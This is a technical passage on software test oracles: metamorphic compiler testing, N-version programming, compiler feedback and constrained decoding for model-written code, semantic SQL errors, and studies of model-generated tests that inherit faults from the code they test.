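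The deletions matter because the compiler cannot know which inputs will occur. It has to translate Q correctly for all of them, and removing statements may change how it optimises the rest. In one case, Le and colleagues started from a program in GCC's test suite that every compiler handled correctly. The program passes some records to a function, which stops the run if any field has the wrong value. Since all the values were right, none of the stop commands ran, and the researchers' tool, Orion, deleted several. This made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy its body into the place where the program called it. Two further optimisations then interfered with each other, and the compiled program no longer set up the record correctly, a bug that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning".

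In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM, and developers confirmed 147 of them as separate bugs. Of these, 95 were wrong-code bugs, 33 were crashes and 19 were performance bugs, such as a compiler that hangs. Wrong-code bugs made up 65% of the total, compared with 34% of the bugs Csmith found in the same two compilers. Le and colleagues regard this as evidence that their method is especially good at finding wrong-code bugs.

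The comparison somewhat favors Orion, which came later, after developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith had revealed. Most of Orion's tests were also variants of programs that Csmith had generated. But the deletions did help find bugs, because none of the original programs triggered one before Orion removed code from them.

False alarms are rare if the original program is well defined, because removing code that never runs cannot introduce undefined behaviour on the chosen inputs. But the record of what ran has to be accurate. The tool that Le and colleagues used to record this sometimes marked a loop as unexecuted when only part of its first line had been skipped. Deleting that loop would have changed the program's correct output, and Orion would have wrongly reported a compiler bug. Before deleting code marked as unexecuted, Orion therefore checks that none of the statements inside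 it ran.

Orion takes its expected outputs from the original program, compiled without optimisation, so it will miss a bug that affects this version and all the variants in the same way. *QEMI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the method to the software that prepares and runs programs for quantum computers, where testers also lack reliable expected outputs.

### Three relations for the median

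Whether a test catches a fault depends on which relation it checks. For example, the faulty median function that returns the mean gives 4 instead of 2 for the list 1, 2, 9. The table tests this function against three relations that are all true of the median.

| Change to 1, 2, 9 | What the median does | What the faulty function does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the list: 9, 1, 2 | Stays the same | Stays at 4 | Error missed |
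| Add 10 to every number: 11, 12, 19 | Rises by 10 | Rises from 4 to 14 | Error missed |
| Raise the largest number: 1, 2, 90 | Stays the same | Rises from 4 to 31 | Error found |

The tester doesn't need to know that the median is 2 for any of these tests. But reordering the list and adding a constant affect the mean and the median in the same way, so these two relations can't expose the error on any list. Raising the largest number does expose it, because the mean depends on how far away the extreme values are and the median doesn't. A tester who writes down this relation has already ruled out the mean as the intended function. A useful relation fails for mistakes someone might plausibly make, so choosing one takes knowledge of the task.

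The relation also has to be true, and it is easy to state one too broadly. For example, raising the largest number in a list leaves the median unchanged only if the list has at least three numbers. The median of 1 and 9 is 5, but the median of 1 and 90 is 45.5. A tester who applied the relation to shorter lists would reject a correct function.

Other errors pass all three tests, such as returning the smallest number or the lower of two middle values. A fourth relation, that reversing the sign of every number should reverse the sign of the median, catches both. For 1, 2, 4, 9, the lower-value version returns 2, but for −1, −2, −4, −9 it returns −4 instead of −2. If the requester wanted the lower value, this is a false alarm, because the relation is based on the usual convention.

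### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Comparing two programs written by different people seems to take less thought than devising a metamorphic relation, since a tester only has to see whether the programs agree. Engineers had a similar idea for running critical systems, called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting an output whenever the two matched.

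Both uses require that the versions rarely fail on the same input. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures are independent.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, all in advanced computing classes, each wrote their own version of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work and received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not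 remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. They checked the outputs against those of a 28th program, taken from an earlier experiment, which had already gone through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's or if the run stopped early.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. Of these inputs, 551 made exactly two programs fail, 343 made three fail, and 361 made four or more fail, including two inputs that made eight fail.

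Some coincidences would happen by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and all failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

The probability that at least two fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this predicts about 127 coincidences in a million inputs, a tenth of the actual number. Their test statistic compares the observed count K with the prediction for n inputs:

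z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.51.

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Programmers working far apart still wrote versions that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of those too. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180.

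### The objections and the reply

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem. They wrote that the result might not extend to other problems and that N-version programming might still be useful. Proponents of the method still criticised the experiment for years, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

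One complaint was that the students had written the programs casually and tested them too little. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students had done their own testing beforehand. On average, the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Experience was not an obvious remedy either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

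The critics also objected that a six-page specification left little room for diversity and that their own study, with a 64-page specification, had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike. They added that the critics had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, so a count of identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. A later NASA experiment tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

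Another objection, from a critic named Joseph, matters more when agreement is used as a check. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no correct majority has failed anyway, because it cannot provide its service. That is right for a system in flight, but a tester who compares two outputs will still notice a problem if both are wrong in different ways. The 1,255 coincidences therefore cannot be taken as the number of errors that a comparison would miss. But if the output is a yes-or-no decision, as in the launch command, two wrong answers must be the same, and a comparison would miss the error.

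Voting helped, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. With independent failures, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million, more than 600 times lower than for single versions. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that aircraft need.

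By contrast, Yang and colleagues saw no shared errors in compilers. They suggest this is because compilers differ greatly inside, which is plausible but untested. Knight and Leveson believed the radar programs also differed in structure and algorithms, but that did not prevent failures on the same inputs.

### Agreement among programs written by models

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

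*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses disagreement to estimate how often a model's programs are wrong. Suppose that every input has one correct output, that a program drawn at random from the model is wrong on a random input with probability e, and that two such programs disagree with probability d. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one of the two is wrong cannot exceed 2e, so

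d ≤ 2e, and therefore e ≥ d/2.

If the programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate. If a model writes programs that compute the mean whenever it is asked for the median, the programs never disagree (d = 0), but they are wrong on nearly every list.

In the experiments, some disagreement appeared for more than two-thirds of the incorrect programs, so up to a third went undetected. The share detected rose with the number of programs and test inputs. The measure also ranked 16 models in nearly the same order as a conventional benchmark with reference answers. This makes it promising for comparing models, but it can rank them well and still be wrong about individual programs.

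When a request has only one meaning, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. Suppose ten programs are asked for a median, and nine return it while one returns the mean. A user who discards all ten rejects nine correct programs. A majority vote would keep those nine, but it would choose the mean if most of the programs had made that mistake. Programs can also disagree because the request is ambiguous. For a list of even length, one program may average the two middle values while another returns the lower one, and both may be acceptable.

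Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness if they often make the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studies how often this happens, using twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages. It attributes the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment partly to ambiguous specifications, but Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults had this cause. If they were right, a clearer prompt may not be enough to make models fail independently.

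*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that human programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a task in the same way. Programs from one model share even more background, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among the students' programs.

### Relations proposed by models

Language models can also propose the metamorphic relations. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,068 fuzz drivers, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a library. Of these, 63.9% could reveal a bug only through a crash, and just 18.9% checked whether the library worked correctly.

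One fuzz driver for a data-compression library computes a checksum for a whole file, computes it again piece by piece, and aborts the run if the two results differ. A logic error in the calculation can therefore cause a crash, even without a correct checksum to compare against.

Qian and colleagues had three models write relations of this kind for ten existing drivers. The researchers checked all 3,475 proposed relations by hand and judged 77.3% applicable. This check matters because a relation that does not hold for a library can make a correct run look like a failure. Turning the relations into working drivers was harder. Of the 12,351 new drivers the models produced, about half (6,228) passed the checks at compilation and during a run.

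The valid drivers reached 18.7% more of the connections between pieces of code than the originals, and they triggered 1,528 unique crashes, which may not all be bugs in the libraries. A driver that tests a relation may stop because the library is wrong, because the model misunderstood what the library was supposed to do, or because the model made a mistake in the driver. Someone who knows the library's purpose has to work out which.

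## Compiler and runtime errors as feedback to models that write code

A compiler is often the first check on code written by a model. It needs no description of the task, and its error messages show where the code breaks a rule of the language, often with a suggested fix. A model can use these messages to correct the code without human help. The compiler can run after the model finishes a program, before the model adds each new piece of code, or at intervals while it writes.

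### Sending error messages back to the model

The simplest method is a loop in which the model writes a complete program and a script compiles it. If compilation fails, the script sends the code and error messages back to the model with a request for a corrected version.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured how much compiler errors help models write code that compiles. They gave 699 programming tasks in C to 16 models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does). Each model had one attempt at each task without a compiler, then up to five with error messages from GCC. All 16 models produced more programs that compiled when they had the messages. The share that compiled rose from 92.0% to 99.9% for Llama 3.3, the largest model, and from 18.0% to 97.4% for a version of Qwen 3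 with only 4 billion parameters.

On the tasks where the compiler helped most, the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Some types of error fell much more than others.

| Error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Call to an undefined function, or no main function | 86.8% |
| Syntax error | 75.5% |
| No code in the answer | 66.5% |
| Code in another language, usually Python | 43.6% |
| Code not marked off from the surrounding text | 35.7% |

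Kjellberg and colleagues attribute the differences to the compiler's error messages. If a function is missing, the compiler names it, and the model only has to add it. But if the whole program is in Python, a C compiler reports it as faulty C, which is a poor clue to the real mistake.

The researchers also read the programs for three of the tasks, 48 written without the compiler and 48 with it, to see whether they worked. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs, which included all those that failed to compile, fell from 26 to 14. Partly correct programs rose from 10 to 18, but correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the compiler made no considerable difference to what the programs did. Three tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the number of working programs clearly rose less than the number that compiled.

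### Blocking invalid code during writing

Models write code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a check at this point. If L is the set of valid programs and s is the text so far, the software accepts a token t only if

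there is some continuation w such that s followed by t and w is in L.

Otherwise it sets the probability of t to zero and picks again. An ordinary compiler cannot perform this check because it rejects nearly every unfinished program.

Early versions checked only the grammar. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that only 6% of the compiler errors in their models' TypeScript code were syntax errors, while the other 94% were failed type checks. They therefore built a checker that also tracks types.

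In one example, a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text represents a whole number. The function has already converted the text to a number called `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. A grammar check would allow the model to close the call here, but the program would not compile because `parseInt` accepts only text. The type checker looks for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to write it.

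This method removed more than half of the compiler errors. When models wrote programs from a description, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For the smallest model on one benchmark, it rose from 29.1% to 30.2%. When the task was to repair code that did not compile, the gain was 37%.

A type rule may require very little. In one of the repaired programs, a function that was supposed to find the largest divisor of a number could end without returning anything for some inputs. The checker forced the model to add another statement, and the model added `return 1`, which Mündler and colleagues consider correct. But `return 0` would have compiled too, because the type rule required only a number.

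In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same checker with the same six models and came to the opposite conclusion about correctness. The models usually produced a higher share of correct programs without the checker. At the least random setting, for example, Qwen 2.5 passed the tests on 82.3% of the tasks in one benchmark without it and 72.3% with it.

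This happened because the checker covers only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid programs, such as one that calls a helper function defined further down. When the checker blocked such a call, the model had to continue with something it would otherwise almost never have written. Sometimes it didn't recover and kept producing text until it ran out of time or tokens.

The two studies also used the checker differently. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without the constraint and kept every program that compiled. They applied the constraint only when the model retried the programs that had failed, so a false alarm could not affect a program that was already valid. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program from the start. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, and it suggests using an incomplete checker only after the real compiler has rejected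 a program.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested grammar checkers whose completeness they deliberately varied. Constrained decoding with a complete checker, meaning one that raises no false alarms, improved correctness by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. With incomplete checkers, correctness fell by as much as 97% compared with the complete version. False alarms do more damage in constrained decoding than in ordinary testing, where a person can dismiss them.

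### Compiling a program before it is finished

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both methods. It checks partial programs while the model is writing, but it runs the real compiler and sends the compiler's error messages to the model. It also works with commercial models where outsiders cannot access the token probabilities that constrained decoding needs.

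They developed it for Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. One rule is that while a program is still using a read-only reference to some data, nothing may change that data. Their example is a function that prepares a message for a log, and it begins with three steps:

1. It creates `tag`, a reference to the header at the start of the message.
2. It deletes the header from the message.
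3. It checks whether `tag` starts with "HIGH" and stores the answer as `prio`.

The second step changes the message while the third still needs the reference, so the compiler rejects the function. If the compiler runs only at the end, the model first writes the rest of the function, and in a longer program it may write hundreds of lines that depend on the mistake.

Constrained decoding would act earlier, but it wouldn't help. It would let the model write `let prio = tag`, because `tag` could be the start of a longer name that the program defines later. It would then block the full stop needed to call an operation on `tag`. The mistake is two lines up, and constrained decoding can't change text that is already written, so the model would have to invent a longer name starting with `tag`.

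Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead turn the unfinished text into a complete program that the compiler can read. They call the tool that does this a sealor. When the model has written `let prio = tag.`, the sealor makes the following changes to a copy:

1. It drops the unfinished `let prio =` and replaces `tag.` with a simple use of `tag`.
2. It adds a placeholder for the text that the function is supposed to return.
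3. It adds the missing closing bracket.

The placeholder fits any type, so it cannot itself cause a type error. The compiler rejects the sealed copy because it uses `tag` after the header is gone. The software then matches the error message to the model's own text and restarts the model with both. The model goes back to the first step and makes `tag` a separate copy of the header, which fixes the error.

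The sealor's design favours missed errors over false alarms. It should never cause the rejection of a partial program that could still become valid, because the model would then discard good code. For example, an undefined name is not yet an error if its definition could still follow. The sealor may let through some programs that can no longer become valid, since the compiler will check the finished program anyway. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved that their sealor raises no false alarms for a small model of Rust. For the full language, they give arguments and tests but no proof.

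All three methods miss the same kind of error. Suppose the model had repaired the function by dropping `tag` and checking whether the shortened message starts with "HIGH". The program would compile, because no reference to the old header remains. But the log would be wrong, because the program would check for the priority in the message body, which doesn't contain it.

### How many programs compile and are still wrong

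Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and a small version of Qwen 3.5, on two kinds of Rust task. The models had to translate C libraries into Rust, and to write small command-line tools using libraries that had recently changed, so that what the models had learned about them was out of date.

The table gives averages over the 14 combinations of model and task. The averages for compiler errors come from the original paper, and the other two columns are calculated from its results for each model.

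| Method | Does not compile | Compiles but fails tests | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 65.9% | about 8% | 26.4% |
| Feedback after writing | 20.7% | about 20% | 59.5% |
| Feedback during and after writing | 13.1% | about 24% | 63.0% |

Feedback more than doubled the share of programs that passed, but it also tripled the share that compiled but were wrong, from about 8% to 24%. Most of the programs that failed without feedback did not compile, while nearly two-thirds of those that failed with feedback during writing did compile.

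The gap was widest for strong models on the translation task. With feedback during writing, 98.2% of GPT 5.3 Codex's translations compiled, but only 61.8% passed the tests. These models had the original C code, which defined what the translation should do.

Removing compiler errors raises correctness for a simple reason. A program that does not compile cannot pass any test, so

share that passes = (share that compiles) × (share of compiling programs that pass).

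Without feedback, 34.1% of the programs compiled and 77% of those passed. With feedback after writing, 79.3% compiled and 75% of those passed. With feedback during writing as well, 86.9% compiled and 73% of those passed. The whole improvement therefore came from more programs compiling. Many programs with a compiler error are otherwise sound and work once the model fixes a wrong type or a missing import.

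The slight fall in the second factor is unsurprising, since the programs that take longest to compile probably belong to harder tasks or weaker models. When feedback came during writing rather than after it, the share of programs that compiled was 7.6 percentage points higher, but the share that passed was only 3.5 points higher.

Neither kind of task is typical of everyday programming. The translations came from the 20 tasks in a set of 100 that two of the models could not solve unaided, and the other tasks required knowledge that the models probably lacked, so the failure rates are higher than most users would see. But passing the tests does not prove a program correct. The command-line tools averaged only 3.23 tests each, so some of the programs in the last column may also be wrong.

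With early feedback, the median error report came 3 lines after the mistake, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran at the end. Reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 error messages instead of 13.8, because one early mistake often causes many later errors. Compared with writing without feedback, early feedback added 135 seconds per task, while running the compiler at the end added 233.

### What a count of 86,726 errors leaves out

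In *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 failed while running. They checked another model against 600 human-labelled programs, then used it to sort the errors by cause.

Most compiler errors were elementary. In C++, 57% were missing imports, where the program used part of a library without loading it. In Java and Rust, the most common compiler error, at 43%, was a value of the wrong type. The most common runtime error in every language except Rust was reading or writing past the end of a list or other block of data.

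Nogueira and colleagues counted only errors that produced a message. They left out programs that printed a wrong answer or ran too long, because sorting those by cause requires reasoning about what each program should have done. The count therefore cannot show how common logic errors are compared with other errors.

Runtime error counts depend partly on which faults a language reports. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the variable that stores it, accounted for 44% of runtime errors in Rust but about 4% in C++. Rust stops the program when this happens, at least in the mode programmers use for testing. In C, C++ and Java, the program normally continues with a wrong number, and the fault is counted only if it causes a crash later. The high figure for Rust therefore does not mean models make more arithmetic mistakes in that language.

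A model's misunderstanding of the input format can also cause a runtime error in one language and a logic error in another. Common input functions in C and C++ skip spaces and empty lines, so a program that expects a different layout may read the wrong values without failing. The usual input functions in Java and Rust are stricter and raise an error.

Some of the models also received error messages and had up to two more attempts. Missing-import errors disappeared in 80% of cases, but only 12% of the programs then passed all their tests. Undeclared-variable errors disappeared in 76% of cases, and 5% of the programs then passed. Of the programs that first failed with a runtime error, roughly a fifth to a third ran after feedback but printed the wrong output.

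These results look much worse than those for Rust in the previous table, where feedback after writing made another 45% of all programs compile and another 33% pass. The models in the larger collection were mostly older and smaller, had fewer attempts, and had to work out a solution to a contest problem. Fixing a compiler error leads to a working program only if the model otherwise understood the task, and the Rust tasks gave the models more information by supplying the original C code, or the library's comments and tests.

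### A database query with the wrong total

Databases also return error messages that a model can use. If a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, contains a misspelled column name, the database returns an error instead of running it, but many other faulty queries run without an error.

Suppose a shop's database has one table of orders and one of payments. It contains a single order for 100, which the customer paid in two instalments. The manager asks a model for the total value of all paid orders, and the model writes this query:

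```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.id;
```

The word `JOIN` tells the database to combine each order with every payment that belongs to it. Since the order has two payments, it appears twice in the combined table:

| Order | Amount | Payment date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 March |
| 1 | 100 | 3 April |

A model might write an SQL query to add up some amounts for a manager. The database returns 200, but the total the manager wanted was 100. The query is valid SQL, so the database gives no error message to send back to the model.

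A general rule against adding up a column whose values the join has repeated would sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose the shop sells subscriptions, the 100 is a monthly price, and each row in the payments table records one month's payment. The customer has then paid 200, and the same query on the same data gives the right answer to a manager who asks for total revenue.

An obvious repair can also be wrong. Changing the first line to `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` tells the database to add each different amount only once, which gives 100 here. If a second customer places and pays for another order of 100, the query will still return 100, although the total is now 200. A test on the original data would not reveal this error.

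*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic errors, which the database does not report. They include queries that give the right result on the present data but would give a wrong one on other data. Semantic errors made up 168 of the 170 mistakes that a model called CodeS made on one standard benchmark, and 658 of 667 on another. The database would have reported only the remaining 11.

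They then built a collection of 2,018 queries, each with the question it was meant to answer, and had experts mark which queries were wrong and why. Models given the question, the database structure and the query judged the query correctly in 75.16% of cases on average, and their other verdicts were missed errors or false alarms. The experiments date from early 2025. Newer models may do better, but they will still need the question to judge the query.

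Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the benchmarks' reference answers, and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed 106 wrong queries in one benchmark, 6.91% of the part they examined, and 16 in the other. One query was supposed to count patients whose level of a blood protein was outside the normal range of 150 to 450, but it also counted patients at exactly 150 or 450, which are normal levels. A model that answered correctly could have lost marks for disagreeing with the reference.

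Wang, Yang and Zhu (2026) tried a similar check on programs in *Agentic Application in Power Grid Static Analysis*, a study of power-grid software. One model wrote scripts for ten tasks, and a second model compared each script with the user's request. They report that without the second model, about 31% of the code ran but did not do what the user wanted. This figure seems to be the difference between two scores, 82.38% with the check and 51.42% without it, on an index that also penalises extra attempts, so it is probably not the share of scripts that were faulty. Ten tasks would also be too few for a precise estimate.

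### Types as part of the specification

Programmers who favour strict languages can reply that richer types would turn many logic errors into compiler errors. For example, a C version of the message function can delete the header by moving the rest of the message forward in memory. A pointer to the old header would then point to the start of the body, and the program would check the wrong text for "HIGH" without any error message. Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent code under a rule that applies to all Rust programs, so the programmer doesn't have to write anything about log messages.

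Other logic errors depend on what a particular program is for. Suppose a shop's program adds a price of 100 euros to a delivery charge of 10 US dollars. If both are plain numbers, the program compiles and prints 110. A programmer can prevent this by defining separate types for euros and dollars and allowing addition only within the same type. The faulty line then no longer compiles, and a model in a feedback loop will get the compiler's error message.

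The compiler can now catch the error because the programmer has written down part of the specification, namely each amount's currency and the rule that euros and dollars should not be added together. In the notation introduced earlier, this removes from K every task that calls for adding euros to dollars, so the compiler can safely reject more programs.

Such a type can also cause false alarms. Accountants sometimes add up all the figures in a file, whatever they stand for, to check later that no record has gone missing. Adding euros to dollars is correct in that case, but the programmer would have to convert both to plain numbers first.

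Many errors still get through. The program may use last year's exchange rate or subtract the delivery charge instead of adding it. A model could also respond to the error message by relabelling the 10 dollars as 10 euros, and the program would then compile and print 110 again.

Types could also prevent the wrong total in the database query. A programmer could give every amount a type that records whether it applies once per order or once per payment, and a checker could reject any query that adds up order amounts after a join with payments. For the subscription business, the programmer would declare the same column as an amount per payment, and the checker would accept the query. The declaration has to come from someone who knows how the shop charges its customers, because the original query and data don't include that information.

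The mean and the median are harder to tell apart by type, because both turn a list of numbers into a single number and so have the same type in most languages. Some languages have types that can require the result to be the middle value of the sorted list. The programmer then has to define the median, including for lists of even length, and prove that the code meets the definition (a later section covers proof checkers).

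## Tests that a model writes from the code it is testing

Most programmers would use tests, not types, to tell a mean from a median, and many now ask a model to write them. Every test needs an expected value. If the model takes that value from the code, the test can only confirm what the code already does. Suppose a programmer asks for a test of the faulty median function that returns the mean, and the generator reads or runs the function first:

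```python
def median(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

def test_median():
    assert median([1, 2, 9]) == 4
```

The test passes and executes every line of the function, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) reports 100%. But the expected value should be 2, so the test does not detect the error and will fail if someone later corrects the function.

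The generated test removes the median from K, the set of possible tasks, even though the requester wanted the median.

### What a regression oracle is good for

Randoop and EvoSuite, two Java test generators that do not use language models, deliberately take expected values from the program they are testing. Randoop makes random calls to the program, guided by the results of earlier ones, and EvoSuite searches for calls that reach more of the code. Both then record what the program returns. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis explain in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) that this assumes the current code is correct. The tools have few other sources for expected values because they receive the code without a description of what it is supposed to do.

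The result is a regression oracle, which is useful when the program already works. Suppose a correct median function returns 2 for the list 9, 1, 2, and EvoSuite records that value. A programmer then rewrites the function for speed and forgets to sort the list. The function now returns 1, the middle entry of the unsorted list, and the test fails, even though nobody worked out the correct median by hand.

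In effect, the test compares the new version of the program with the old one. It can't detect a fault that both versions share, and it fails when a programmer changes the behaviour on purpose, for example by switching to the lower of two middle values.

Language models could in principle do better, because they can use the function's name and comments along with the definition of a median learned in training. A model might therefore write 2 as the expected value even though the code returns 4.

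### Whether models follow the code or the task

Konstantinou and colleagues used code from 24 Java projects. They showed models an assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, and asked whether it was correct. In the cases discussed here, the assertion was always correct, and the model saw it with either the original code or a copy with a small fault added. A model that judged the assertion by the code's intended behaviour would give the same answer for both versions.

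GPT-5-mini accepted 92.5% of the correct assertions when given the original class (the unit of Java code that contains the function), but only 65.4% when given the faulty copy. Four older models also accepted fewer correct assertions when given faulty code. For one of them, GPT-4o-mini, a warning that the code might contain bugs made little difference.

The names of tests and variables also affected GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which fell by up to 15.4 percentage points when the researchers replaced them with labels such as `test0` and `var1`. A test name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` contains part of the specification, which the model no longer had after the renaming.

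In a follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how many faults the resulting tests caught. They had five models write ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems. They kept only programs that ran normally but gave a wrong output, so every fault was a logic error. They also dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. A generated test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference program passed it.

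Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, they detected about 14%. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, an earlier study (2024), found a similar gap between tests written from correct and incorrect code. Tests detected 13.5% of bugs when the models were given correct code and 7.1% when they were given incorrect code.

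Giving the models the description as well as the faulty code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap either.

Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the difference. Line coverage was above 95% in most conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with a self-checking step and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

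The expected values are the better explanation. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference gave different outputs on the test's input, whatever the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more. The other tests must often have paired an input that triggered the fault with a wrong expected value, as in the test that requires 4 for the list 1, 2, 9. The researchers did not directly measure whether the expected values were correct.

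Even the better method missed three faults in four, partly because hard faults were selected. Another likely cause is that a model that misreads the task when writing the program may misread it the same way when writing the tests, even if it can't see the code.

Hiding the code can also make a model's assertions less accurate. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 recent bugs from Java projects, each with a test known to expose it. They removed the assertions from the tests and asked two models to write new ones. They counted the new assertions as accurate if the test then failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Accuracy was 41% when the models saw only the rest of the test, and 54% when they also saw the whole buggy class.

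Much of that gain came from more answers compiling. The share that compiled rose from 49% to 76%, because the class shows which functions exist and what types they use. Among the answers that compiled, the accurate share (accuracy divided by the compilation rate) fell from about 83% to 70%. The buggy code did not necessarily cause this fall, since the extra answers that compiled may have been for harder tests. Based on these figures, it may still be better to give a model the names and types it needs without the body of the function.

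### Tests that protect a fault

When a faulty change enters a real project, a generated test can make the fault harder to remove. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this with 145 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from the Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

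The researchers made 60,780 faulty versions of the changed code by altering details such as an operator or a constant. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect when shown both the correct and the faulty function. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code and the faulty new code and had up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. It never saw the correct version.

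Test generators of this kind usually keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given. If that code is faulty, this rule discards every test that would have revealed the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, to count the tests that the usual rule discards.

| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
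|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Protects the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Does not detect the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is wrong about both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that protected the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. The exact shares are uncertain because a few pull requests produced many of the protecting tests, but protecting tests were more common in all three projects.

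In one SciPy example, the added fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with the default settings raised an error. A plain crash test would have reported the error, but the generated test passed only if the call raised one. In each project, between 37% and 57% of the protecting tests expected an exception.

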